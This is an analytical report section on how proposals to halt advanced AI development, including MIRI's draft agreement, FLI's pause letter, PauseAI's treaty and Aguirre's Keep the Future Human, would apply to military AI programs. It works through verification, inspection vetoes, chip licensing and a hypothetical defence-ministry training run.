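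The rule would be awkward for mobile forces. Three servers with eight H100s each exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, whether they are in one building or aboard a warship. Declared facilities must be accessible to inspectors, and the draft suggests that inspection teams should be able to reach them from an international airport within 12 hours, so a navy would probably have to keep its shipboard systems within the limit.

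### What armed forces may still do

The agreement limits training rather than possession, so armed forces could keep running the models they already have. The Pentagon, for example, could continue to offer commercial models to its staff, provided the computers were in declared facilities or below the 16-chip limit. The Pentagon could also improve the instructions it gives a model, since prompting doesn't change the model's parameters.

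The drafters admit that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking what an existing one is doing. A military could use existing models for banned research, such as finding cheaper ways to train their successors. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that current models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but models have improved greatly since then. Monitoring such work in a military data center might require outsiders to read what officers ask the models, which is far more intrusive than measuring the building's power use.

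Research on specific applications also remains legal if it does not advance general abilities. The article's examples, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, are civilian, but it does not exclude military applications. A small model that recognizes vehicles in aerial photographs would be acceptable for the same reason as one that finds tumors in scans.

For a larger model, a ministry could seek a carveout under Article IV.4, which lets the CTB authorize runs above 10^24 FLOP for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General deems safe. The Executive Council oversees the CTB. It initially consists of the United States and China, and each member can veto its decisions, so China could block a carveout for an American weapon without giving a reason.

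The United States and China could also agree to tolerate carveouts for each other's armed forces. Under Article XIV, they could even amend the agreement to exempt their militaries, because amendments take effect when the council reaches consensus, and other member states may only submit recommendations. Rivalry between the two countries is the main protection against such a deal, and that protection would weaken if both governments came to want the same exemption.

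### Inspecting a military data center

Article VII requires states to accept continuous on-site verification at all declared clusters. Possible methods include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Under paragraph 5, the CTB would adapt the methods to each site according to how sensitive it is for national security and how likely AI work is there. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security for those who did enter.

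The notes describe this as a compromise with militaries and intelligence agencies that want no monitoring. Some of their computers may exceed the 16-chip limit for work unrelated to AI. The ban still applies to these sites in full, and the drafters consider it necessary to verify that no dangerous AI work happens there.

Some checks reveal little about what a computer is calculating. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one. A military could connect its chips with slow cables, which would let it use existing models but make large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could check the cables and the network traffic without reading the data. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors similarly weighed and sometimes scanned vehicles at the gates of former missile plants but did not enter the plants.

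But the drafters think measurements from outside a data center provide only some clues, and would prefer to combine them with cameras, inspectors and monitoring devices in the chips. They estimate that chip-based monitoring strong enough to resist a determined state is two to five years away. Until then, they expect verification to require either a continuous human presence or switching the chips off. So the automated methods that are supposed to replace foreign inspectors at military sites may not work in the agreement's first years, when trust between the parties would be lowest.

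Under Article VII, if the CTB concludes that it cannot verify what a cluster is doing, the owner must turn the hardware off and let inspectors or approved devices confirm that it stays off. A defence ministry that kept everyone out would therefore lose the use of its chips. But each council member can veto CTB decisions, so the United States could probably block an order to shut down a Pentagon cluster, as could China for a cluster run by its own army. Every other member, including Britain and India, would have no veto.

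According to the notes, using different procedures for different sites could damage the agreement if states consider them unfair. Exempting some rooms at one country's base from foreign visits would soon lead other countries to ask for the same exemption.

### The veto over challenge inspections

Routine monitoring covers only the sites a state declares. Under Article X, any party with credible information about dangerous AI activities may request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus.

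MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, describes this as unanimous consensus in a council that consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Under Article III, a proposal fails if the members cannot agree, and no clause requires a member to recuse itself when the suspected site is its own. On a plain reading, either country can block an inspection on its own soil or an ally's. China could block an inspection in Russia, and the United States could block one in Israel, while a country with no ally on the council would have to open its bases whenever the two members agreed.

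The drafters modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless the executive council votes to stop it by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. In a council of two, excluding the accused would leave the accuser to decide alone. That might be acceptable, because the draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would restrict their use for harassment or spying. Another solution would be to add neutral members, since the agreement allows the council to expand.

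Once the council approves an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, others may watch the site, and officials from another party may search people and vehicles as they leave. In a day, the state could erase a model from the computers, but it could not remove 100,000 chips unnoticed.

The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the team. The CTB would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to prevent disputes when a team arrives. A state could still weaken future inspections by keeping the most experienced inspectors off the list, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the IAEA's inspectors. The team may tell the council only what is relevant to the agreement, so inspectors who found an unrelated weapon would have to keep it secret.

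A council member can also veto the later stages of enforcement against itself. Under Article XI, the council determines whether a state has violated the agreement and may then require it to give up hardware or call for sanctions. These decisions need consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. But a veto on carveouts or monitored training runs makes the halt stricter, because the work is illegal unless both countries allow it.

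### Detecting a program without the council's help

The United States and China can use their own intelligence services without each other's permission. Article X commits both to independent verification, and the CTB must give them all information relevant to compliance, unfiltered. Parties promise not to interfere with each other's lawful intelligence collection or conceal sites in ways that impede it. Past arms control treaties used similar language, mostly to cover satellites.

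The definition in this draft also includes cyber and signals intelligence. A defence ministry might worry that the promise would stop it from expelling foreign hackers from its network. The clause protects only methods that are consistent with international law, and governments disagree about when hacking is lawful. The parties would need to settle that question before most militaries could accept the clause.

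The chance of discovery depends mainly on cluster size. The table uses the speed assumed in the test case and Scher and colleagues' assessments of how easily authorities could find a site.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips alone | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Difficulty of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
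| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite hard |

A hidden run slightly above the legal limit is more plausible than one like the ministry's. A group of 1,000 chips could finish it in 12 days, and the drafters are unsure whether anyone could detect the chips.

Sales records might expose a smaller site, since even a classified program probably bought its chips through companies that keep them. Chinese programs may be harder to trace this way because smugglers had already brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into the country, by the drafters' estimate. The drafters also suggest visiting all aluminum smelters, which use about as much electricity as a large data center, in case a government has secretly converted one. After the first two years, international verification would concentrate on secret state projects.

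Scher and colleagues concede that foreign intelligence may not be able to see inside military facilities, so they rely partly on whistleblowers. Their draft agreement protects employees, contractors and public officials who report violations in good faith, either to the coalition or to any party. It voids secrecy agreements that would prevent such reports, forbids criminal prosecution of whistleblowers and obliges other states to offer them asylum. Miotti and Wasil's draft requires only "appropriate" protections.

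In effect, an American military engineer could report an illegal training run directly to the Chinese government, and the United States would have promised not to prosecute. Few governments have accepted anything like that. If a government punished a whistleblower anyway, the matter would go to the council, where the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Whistleblowers from those two countries might therefore need the offer of asylum more than the promise of immunity.

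### When a party may use force

Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against a state that is developing ASI or is about to, whether or not that state has joined the agreement. These may include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military attacks on data centers. The state that acts needs credible evidence but not the council's permission.

Article II makes the evidence easier to obtain by presuming that unauthorized training above the limits is an attempt to build ASI. A government would not have to prove what a rival's general intended, because evidence of a large illegal run could be enough.

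Several conditions are meant to prevent abuse. The response must be necessary and proportionate, and force is a last resort. A state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in an emergency or when time is short. It must limit harm to civilians and publicly explain what it is attacking, why, and when it will stop. It may not use the threat of ASI as an excuse to annex territory or change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or treat it as an act of aggression.

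The council reviews each action afterwards and can respond if it finds the action unjustified. But its members, the United States and China, are the two states most able to attack a distant data center. If the consensus rule applies, each could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The review would then restrain other countries more than these two, whose conflict would be the most dangerous.

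Scher and colleagues argue for stating these consequences openly, because deterrence works only if a government understands what it risks. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear program and the Israeli and American airstrikes of June 2025 as evidence that states already act this way. But Iran has no nuclear weapons. If China bombed an American military data center, or the United States bombed a Chinese one, the attacker could not be very confident that the other would honor a promise not to retaliate.

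The legal basis is also uncertain. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Member states could arguably consent in advance to some actions against themselves, but a country that never joined would not have consented.

Abecassis, one of the paper's four lead authors, describes a defensive military coalition as a key way to think about the agreement and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. In such a coalition, armies would help enforce the halt as well as obey it. The comparison fits best when the coalition acts against outsiders. If the suspected program belonged to a leading member, the coalition would have to threaten one of the two armies it depended on.

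Still, Article XII makes vetoing an inspection risky. A government that refused to let inspectors into a suspicious site would give its rival another reason to believe it was breaking the agreement, and the rival could respond with sanctions or sabotage without the council's consent. A government that was complying would therefore have a strong reason to let the inspectors in, unless it cared more about protecting other secrets at the site, though one that was breaking the agreement might still prefer the risk to an inspection.

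### Earlier and later versions

The proposal originally gave more power to an international organization. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk posted in August, outlined a body that would monitor AI development and enforce the bans. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turned that idea into an International Superintelligence Agency. Its executive council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and no member would have a veto.

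| Matter | Draft on the book's website | Agreement of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | United States and China must both agree |
| Carveout for a large run | Two-thirds of the council | CTB decides, but either country can veto |
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Legal if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Needs written approval from both countries' inspectors |
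| Information about legal runs | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation | Goes to the United States and China |

Under the earlier draft, eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to a suspected American or Chinese military site. Both drafts have the same 24-hour rule, limit inspections to 20 a year and require both sides to approve the inspectors. Both also apply the ban to militaries, which may not want monitoring, according to the notes in both. But the earlier Article VII only calls for different verification at sensitive sites, while the November text expressly provides for foreign inspectors to have less physical access.

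The November version would give a defense ministry less privacy when training a legal model, because the rival's inspectors must approve the run and the rival receives information about it. However, a U.S. or Chinese ministry with an illegal site would be safer than under the earlier draft, which is better suited to catching a superpower that cheats.

The November version may be easier for a superpower to sign. Earlier notes on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website suggested that states might distrust a strong central agency, and that a bilateral arrangement could let them keep more autonomy and secrecy. They also warned that special treatment of military sites might seem unfair, "especially if the decision making around these processes is unbalanced". The November notes repeat the warning about unfairness but omit the clause about decision making, although a council of two is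 considerably less balanced than a council of 15.

In 2026, Scher and colleagues presented the paper at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The conference version contains the main argument and refers readers to the longer paper for the agreement's articles, so it does not change the rules for military sites, the inspection procedure or the veto. It keeps the same training thresholds and repeats the warning that member states might secretly back an ASI project.

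### Objections, and how the halt might end

One objection is that the agreement leaves too many chips in existence. A government that broke the rules would already own the machines it needed, and its rivals might have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues concede this, and say that if the world dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, a state might need a decade or more to build what it needed for ASI. They still chose to let existing models keep running, because they were optimistic that good verification and firm enforcement would stop a rogue state. An army's declared cluster is the hardest case for that choice, because its owner also controls the soldiers around it.

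The withdrawal rules are meant to reduce the same danger. A state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over all its clusters above the chip limit or make them permanently unusable. Miotti and Wasil's treaty is much less strict, requiring six months' notice and letting a departing state keep its chips. The United States and China seem unlikely to ship their military computers abroad in order to leave, and the drafters acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters.

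A second objection is that the agreement could help authoritarian governments, because it centralizes computing, monitors training and tracks researchers. The drafters reply that an unrestricted race is more dangerous, since it could leave one to ten people in control of an ASI. They add that multilateral controls and narrow legal powers would reduce the risk of abuse. This reply addresses whether a halt is more dangerous than a race, but not the worry that a government could use its existing models for surveillance or repression. The agreement does not forbid such uses, and its provision for sensitive sites could let security agencies operate these models with less outside scrutiny than companies receive.

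People in online discussions have also disagreed about whether the agreement has an exit plan. Critics see no path from a long halt to the safe development of advanced AI. Defenders reply that the agreement's governing body can change the rules, and that MIRI wants humanity to build ASI eventually, after much more preparation. If that body began to approve advanced development, MIRI's plan could end up quite similar to the one the critics prefer.

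Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers might first need a years-long record of success and a consensus that their methods would work for ASI. States might also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored AI development project that "proceeds with due caution". The paper does not specify who would run the project or whether armed forces could use what it built. Unlike MAGIC, the project would not be exempt from the halt, but the LessWrong objection to an exempt international builder would apply if states let the project start too soon.

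Only the council can amend the agreement, so it would presumably decide when the conditions had been met. That would let the United States and China keep the ban in force against the wishes of every other member, or end it together.

### The ministry's run under the MIRI agreement

The ministry's cluster is 6,250 times the largest size that a state may leave undeclared. Its training run reaches the monitoring limit in 100 seconds and the ban's limit in under three hours. The run is not exempt because of its 8-bit arithmetic, its military purpose or the location of the machines. The ministry would need a carveout, and a general-purpose military model would be unlikely to get one.

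If an American or Chinese ministry used a declared site, the other country's inspectors or instruments would be monitoring it. Even with limited access, they could detect the fast connections and heavy power use of a large training run. The ministry could refuse the monitoring, but that would openly breach the agreement. Its government might block a formal finding of violation, but the other country could still decide on its own to respond.

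The agreement's deadlines favor the ministry if the site is undeclared. A state accused of breaking the rules has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. After five days, the run would have used 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, 43 times the limit. If the council then immediately approved an inspection, the state could wait another 24 hours before letting inspectors in, and the run would be just over half finished. Members could ask for an inspection sooner, and they would probably have noticed the site during its construction. But if the site were American or Chinese, its government could refuse consent and finish the run, unless its rival was willing to sabotage or attack the data center.

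If a contractor does the run, the state must prevent it, just as it must refrain from its own. The company may own the chips but must keep them in a declared facility. Its employees could report the project to a foreign government even if the contract is classified. A ministry that wanted to cheat might take a greater risk by using a contractor, because doing so would leave more sales records and involve more people outside the chain of command.

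The narrow variant is also illegal without a carveout, since it uses the same amount of computation. The navy could reasonably argue that a model for finding submarines cannot become an ASI, and the Director-General might agree. But China would still have little reason to let the US Navy build a better submarine detector, or the United States to let China's navy do so. Either country could veto the carveout without claiming that the model posed the kind of danger the agreement was meant to address.

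Applying would be risky for the navy because it would have to let CTB staff examine its sonar recordings and give them copies of the model on request. Article XIII says that states will not gain access to models they did not train, but Article X requires the CTB to withhold nothing relevant to compliance from the United States or China. Article XIII would probably prevail because it is more specific, but a navy would want written confirmation. The navy could avoid the problem by training a much smaller model, since a run of up to 10^22 FLOP would need no approval and would take about a week on 16 H100s.

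## Pause campaigns, open letters and Keep the Future Human

Campaigners usually write for the public rather than for negotiators, and their texts are often much shorter than a treaty needs to be. The best-known example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. More than 31,000 people have signed the letter.

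### A request to laboratories, with governments in reserve

The letter's signatories call on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They want the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If this can't happen quickly, they want governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

"All AI labs" could include a defence ministry's laboratory, but nothing else in the letter suggests that this was intended. The second request is for governments to impose a moratorium on others, and it is unclear whether they would have to obey it themselves. The letter never mentions armed forces, defence or national security, so this report classifies it as silent.

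The Future of Life Institute explained its choice of audience nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The call addressed "a very small pool of actors" who could train such models, a fair description of the field in early 2023, and the institute hoped that the companies racing each other would stop and coordinate. To people who feared that other countries would catch up, the institute replied that six months was too short for that. The same reply would not work for a 20-year halt, such as the one in *A Narrow Path*, because it would give a secret military program plenty of time.

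In the same answers, the institute does list weaponization among the harms that AI of any size can cause, and it mentions its support for arms control on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. But that campaign concerns how armies use AI, and a limit on autonomous weapons would not stop an army from training a very large general-purpose model.

The letter's arguments have different implications for government and military programs. One is that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such important decisions, which an elected government could accept while continuing its own program. Another is that nobody should develop powerful AI before being confident that the risks are manageable, which applies equally to military programs. We can't tell from the signatures which argument matters more for armies, because the institute's staff wrote the text with a few outside experts and heads of nonprofits,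 and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

The letter gives no compute threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the defence ministry's run in the test case would be about five times larger and would probably produce a more powerful model than GPT-4. But the ministry could reply that the request was not meant for it, or wait six months.

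### PauseAI's treaty

PauseAI, a nonprofit that coordinates volunteers and local groups, announced its first protest in May 2023. It wants governments to make a pause compulsory through a treaty, and it has revised its proposal several times. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 and a treaty signed by every UN member state. By February 2025, the headline demand referred to "the most powerful general AI systems" instead of GPT-4 (PauseAI, 2025). PauseAI also wanted a new, faster treaty-making process in which no single country had a veto. It called American and Chinese involvement crucial but sought support from all countries.

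Both versions would allow training large general AI systems only if their safety can be guaranteed. The rule covers models with more than 10^12 parameters or trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It also covers smaller models with high enough expected capabilities, which in the 2025 version means a score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever solve the alignment problem, in which case the ban would be permanent.

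PauseAI proposes an international agency, similar to the IAEA, that would approve each deployment and any training run for a model above a certain size, such as one billion parameters. To find forbidden runs, it suggests tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centers and rewarding whistleblowers. All of these could work at a military site if inspectors were allowed in.

Neither version mentions armed forces, defence or national security, and neither specifies whose training runs need approval. PauseAI writes that "countries or companies" can't be expected to pause alone, and that a superintelligence is too powerful for a single company or country to control. Exempting armies would make little sense on either ground. But the treaty measures don't specify whom they bind, so the proposal is better classified as silent than as general coverage, though it is a close call.

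The April version (PauseAI, 2026) calls the agency the AI Safety Agency. It also newly allows a large enough coalition of countries to veto the deployment of a safe superhuman system, or object to the instructions and values that its operators give it. An army's rivals might therefore together block the orders for a military system as well as its release. In the MIRI draft, by contrast, a single superpower can block a decision. The PauseAI veto concerns deployment, so by itself it would not stop a state from training such a system and keeping it in reserve.

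PauseAI's other pages add little about state programs. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI attributes a race to the bottom among companies to "market dynamics" and asks governments to step in. Armies respond more to fear of other armies than to markets, so a remedy for commercial competition may not work on them. On China, PauseAI answers that the treaty would need China's signature, and that a controlling government has more reason than most to fear an uncontrollable technology. That argument addresses the Chinese leadership's interests, but not what China or the United States might do in secret after signing.

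PauseAI's *Implementing a Pause internationally*, an older policy page, describes a pause as an international ban on creating superintelligence and discusses controls on chips and algorithms. It suggests that governments should at some point stop hardware from becoming more capable. The page does not discuss state programs, but such a limit would affect armies even if the treaty did not mention them, because they buy chips from the same few manufacturers as everyone else.

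PauseAI also wants individual countries to act without waiting for a treaty, "especially the US (or California, specifically)". Many of the leading AI companies are based in California, and a pause there could stop Google, for example. It could not bind the Pentagon, however it was worded, because a state has no power to regulate the federal armed forces.

If the treaty covers ministries, the ministry would need the agency's approval before starting the run, which is ten times over the 10^25 FLOP limit. The agency could approve it only if somebody could guarantee the model's safety. Nobody knows how to do that, so the run would be illegal. A contractor would face the same limit and would have more trouble arguing that the treaty didn't cover it.

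The sonar model is different because PauseAI does not want to restrict narrow systems, giving cancer diagnosis as an example. However, its approval requirement applies to "AI models" above a certain size, whether general or narrow. The navy might therefore have to show its model to the agency even though the ban would not apply.

### Aguirre's agreements "between governments to stop themselves"

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for closing the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence while continuing to develop AI as a tool. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wrote the essay in a personal capacity and published it in March 2025. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one or two of these properties would face lighter rules.

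Aguirre is more explicit than the open letter or PauseAI about states as AI developers. He argues that stopping AGI would require governments to restrain corporations, and also "agreements between governments to stop themselves". At least the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, then agree on verification strong enough that neither suspected the other of defecting.

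In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre observes that armies have not created cloned or genetically engineered supersoldiers, although they probably could, and stresses that this was their own choice. Other countries have a poor record of preventing a major power from developing something it badly wants. In another footnote, Aguirre says the military exemption in the EU's AI Act contributes to the law's limited reach, which he considers one of its flaws. The essay falls under general coverage because its central proposal binds states, but the limits it sets do not name military development.

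Aguirre's detailed rules are less consistent. Countries that host AI systems would cap the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP, and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. Those caps apply regardless of who built the system. But in Aguirre's example of how to begin, the US executive branch asks "all companies" based in the United States, doing business there or using American-made chips to stop runs that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, companies would also have to register runs above 10^25 FLOP. Neither step mentions government laboratories, and a president could carry out both without limiting what the Pentagon trains.

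The gap would narrow in later stages. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would create an international agency, and its agreed limits would be legally binding in every signatory country. The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improved or raise it if safety research succeeded. Governments would accept limits on all AI in their territory, which ought to include their own systems.

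### Permission from a remote governor

*Keep the Future Human* proposes building much of the enforcement into the chips. A cluster with fast connections and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP per second, roughly 1,000 H100s, would stop computing unless it regularly received permission from a remote "governor". The governor would receive a record of how much computation the cluster had done, but not the models or their data.

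This scheme could reach an army more effectively than a law addressed to companies, because the army's chips come from the same factories. Aguirre expects hardware controls to make cheating harder even for countries. But a defence ministry would find the scheme hard to accept, because the company that sold the chips would be the governor by default. The Pentagon's largest clusters would depend on Nvidia's continued permission, and a foreign army with American chips would depend on an American company, which Washington could pressure in a crisis.

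Aguirre offers a partial solution, in which the chips accept a license only if a set number of governors sign it. If five governments held keys and any three could renew a license, no single rival could switch off the army's machines, and the army could not license itself. It is unclear whether a general would trust three foreign governments more than Nvidia.

The essay's liability rules would have less effect on states. Anyone who built or ran a highly autonomous, general and intelligent system would be liable for the harm it caused, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst conduct. In the United States, these rules would do little to deter the armed forces. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), the Supreme Court refused to let people sue the federal government on this no-fault basis for damage caused by sonic booms from military planes. Since 1988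 the court has also given military contractors a defence against some claims over faulty designs that the government approved. Congress could change both rules, but Aguirre's outline doesn't include either change.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre tells national security officials that an AGI race between the United States and China would decide only "which nation superintelligence gets first", because the system would take power from whoever built it. He wants the government to fund secure chips, provably reliable software and scientific research with AI instead of a Manhattan Project for AGI. He doesn't rule out AI in weapons and command systems, but says it must be trustworthy and that current AI isn't.

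*Keep the Future Human* gives armies work to do under a halt, which most other campaign texts do not. This may persuade a government that believes AGI would be uncontrollable, but one that expects to control its own AGI would see the program as a poor substitute for AGI. Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, which proposes a single international developer, but thinks it would take even more political will.

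### The ministry's run under Aguirre's cap

The ministry's run is a tenth of the training cap, so it would normally be legal. If the rules covered state laboratories, the ministry would still have to report the run and get permission for the cluster.

| Aguirre's rule | Limit | The ministry's cluster and run |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | Above both |
| Permission from a governor | 10^18 FLOP per second | 100 times the limit |
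| Cap on training | 10^27 FLOP | One tenth of the cap |
| Cap on operating speed | 10^20 FLOP per second | At the cap if one AI system used the whole cluster |

At the cluster's usual speed, the ministry could continue training for

10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^20 FLOP per second = 10^7 seconds,

or almost four months, before it reached the cap.

Aguirre's method of counting could put the ministry's model over the cap, because a model's total includes the computation behind any model it was built on and any AI that produced its training data. Suppose the ministry trained its model on text from a commercial model that had taken 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The total would then be 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP, just over the cap, although the ministry's own training accounted for less than a tenth of it. The military versions of commercial models that the Pentagon reportedly plans to train could also exceed the cap,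 since the starting model's computation would count in full.

The cap might also fall. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the agency lowered the cap at that rate from March 2025, the cap would reach 10^26 FLOP in about autumn 2027. The ministry's run would then be at the limit, and would become illegal soon afterwards.

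Besides the caps, a developer would need a national authority's approval before training a system strong in all three properties. A general model that could act on its own at expert level would need approval, but one that only answered questions probably would not. The ministry would need approval from an authority within its own government. A contractor's position would be clearer, because the registration rule names companies and the contractor might also be liable for harm.

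The sonar model would get the lightest treatment under the risk categories. It might match an expert at finding submarines, but it would not be general and would not need to act without supervision. The categories would not require the navy to get approval before training it, but the reporting rule and the permission for the cluster would still apply because they depend only on computation.

### The pause button and its licensers

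Campaigners have also tried to work out how a pause would be enforced. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), whose eight authors include PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training above a threshold by controlling access to chips. The design combines restrictions built into chips, tracking of chips and their buyers, and legal controls on production and export. The September 2025 version sets no threshold of its own, though it mentions 10^25 FLOP as a figure in other proposals.

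One of their tools, offline licensing, gives each chip a budget of computation. A chip that uses up its budget shuts down or slows drastically until its owner gets a new license. The license can arrive on physical media, so the method works on machines with no internet connection, which makes it suitable for secret military sites. To stop the ministry's cluster at 10^25 FLOP, the licenser would give each chip

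10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^5 chips = 10^20 FLOP.

A chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second would use up this budget in 28 hours. Running an existing model also uses the budget, so an army that used its chips heavily would need new licenses almost every day. It would have to trust the licenser to keep issuing licenses during a war.

The outcome then depends on who issues the licenses. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a "national regulator or treaty body", as if the choice were an administrative detail. It may be one for a company, but a ministry would be applying either to another part of its own government or to an international body that could include enemy states. If a national regulator could issue as many licenses as it liked, the state could pause everyone except itself.

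The paper also leaves this possibility open elsewhere. It would let "authorized actors" operate very large clusters above the limit, and let only "trusted actors" buy powerful chips. It doesn't specify whether a state may authorize its own army, which the state would surely trust. An international body would run the proposed chip registry, but it might lack "formal enforcement authority over sovereign nations". That body could warn other governments and chip suppliers, who might then cut off sales or software updates.

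The paper is silent on military AI development. It mentions armed forces only indirectly, for example when describing existing export controls, and cites the Defense Department as a partner in the American Covid vaccine program. Under its proposals, governments would set quotas, inspect shipments and punish offenders, and the development to be stopped is mostly private.

Al Ramiah and colleagues' arms control models include both the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds every member alike, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which exempts five states. They praise both for combining clear rules with inspections, but don't choose between equal rules and exemptions, the point an army would care about most. They concede that the nuclear system has struggled to enforce its rules on states such as North Korea.

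Armies would also be unusually good at defeating these tools. According to the paper, licensing through firmware, the basic software on a chip, could be ready within a year, but well-funded opponents might tamper with it. Stronger versions need new hardware and several years of research. Another tool limits the connections between chips, but the paper notes that Google DeepMind researchers have trained large models with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed. An army might use such methods to spread a forbidden training run across several bases.

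### A prohibition that names no one

The Future of Life Institute released a shorter appeal, the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until, at least, there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support.

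The sentence doesn't say who the prohibition would apply to. Read literally, it covers every developer, including governments and armies, because it prohibits an activity. But prohibitions often exempt the state without objection. Many countries, for example, prohibit the manufacture of machine guns but order them for their armies. A government could ban private superintelligence, exempt its defence ministry and claim to have met the demand. The signatories could object that development was continuing, and they would have the better argument. But the sentence doesn't expressly rule out the government's reading, so it is classified here as silent on government and military programs.

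The signatories disagree about what they signed. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. An army that met the safety conditions could continue under Russell's reading, but would have to stop along with everyone else under a global ban.

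The material accompanying the statement is mostly about companies. Aguirre criticizes "the path AI corporations are taking" in the press release, and the introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence* refers to the stated goals of "leading AI companies". But the introduction also lists national security risks among the reasons for concern. Jon Wolfsthal, a signatory and former National Security Council official, says in Hardin's release that developers "and their funders" must know that such a system can't escape control before anyone releases it. His reference to funders covers the armed forces when they pay for AI.

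The signatories also include Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter, Andrew Yao, a prominent Chinese computer scientist. Neither signature commits a government, but either man might have found it harder to sign a text that named the American or Chinese military.

The statement is too short to settle the test case. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the introduction requires it to significantly outperform them on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The ministry would deny that its model met either definition, and the sonar model clearly meets neither. A treaty would need a limit that officials could check before training ended. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to put the statement into practice,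 and their version binds governments.

### Does the silence matter?

Campaigners have given reasons for keeping their demands simple, but none of those reasons explains why the demands leave out armies. According to its introduction, the 2025 statement aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI distinguishes its ultimate goal, preventing catastrophe, from its "public ask", a pause that eventually rests on a binding treaty. People can support such a demand without first agreeing on how to inspect a military data center.

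Still, a proposal can cover militaries in a few words, as Yudkowsky did in a March 2023 magazine article. An open letter of several hundred words has room for that, though a slogan may not.

The omission may do little harm in a treaty, because the parties are states and their armies' conduct counts as their own, but it is riskier in a national statute. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court held that England's ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not apply in state-run prisons, because the Health Act 2006 did not bind the Crown. If Parliament copied a campaign's demand into a law with the same omission, the Ministry of Defence could rely on the same rule. This risk applies both to *Keep the Future Human*, which begins with national action, and to PauseAI, which welcomes such action.

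Campaigns that leave armies out also postpone an argument they will have to face. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) repeats its earlier objection that a moratorium would work only if every government and every computer firm obeyed it. The project, a group of internet policy researchers, doubts that countries such as the United States, China and Russia would trust each other enough to stop, or let foreigners inspect their most advanced systems. It expects the military advantages of leading in AI to tempt states to defect. A campaign can answer that verification would reduce the temptation, but only if it has already made clear that armies must stop too.

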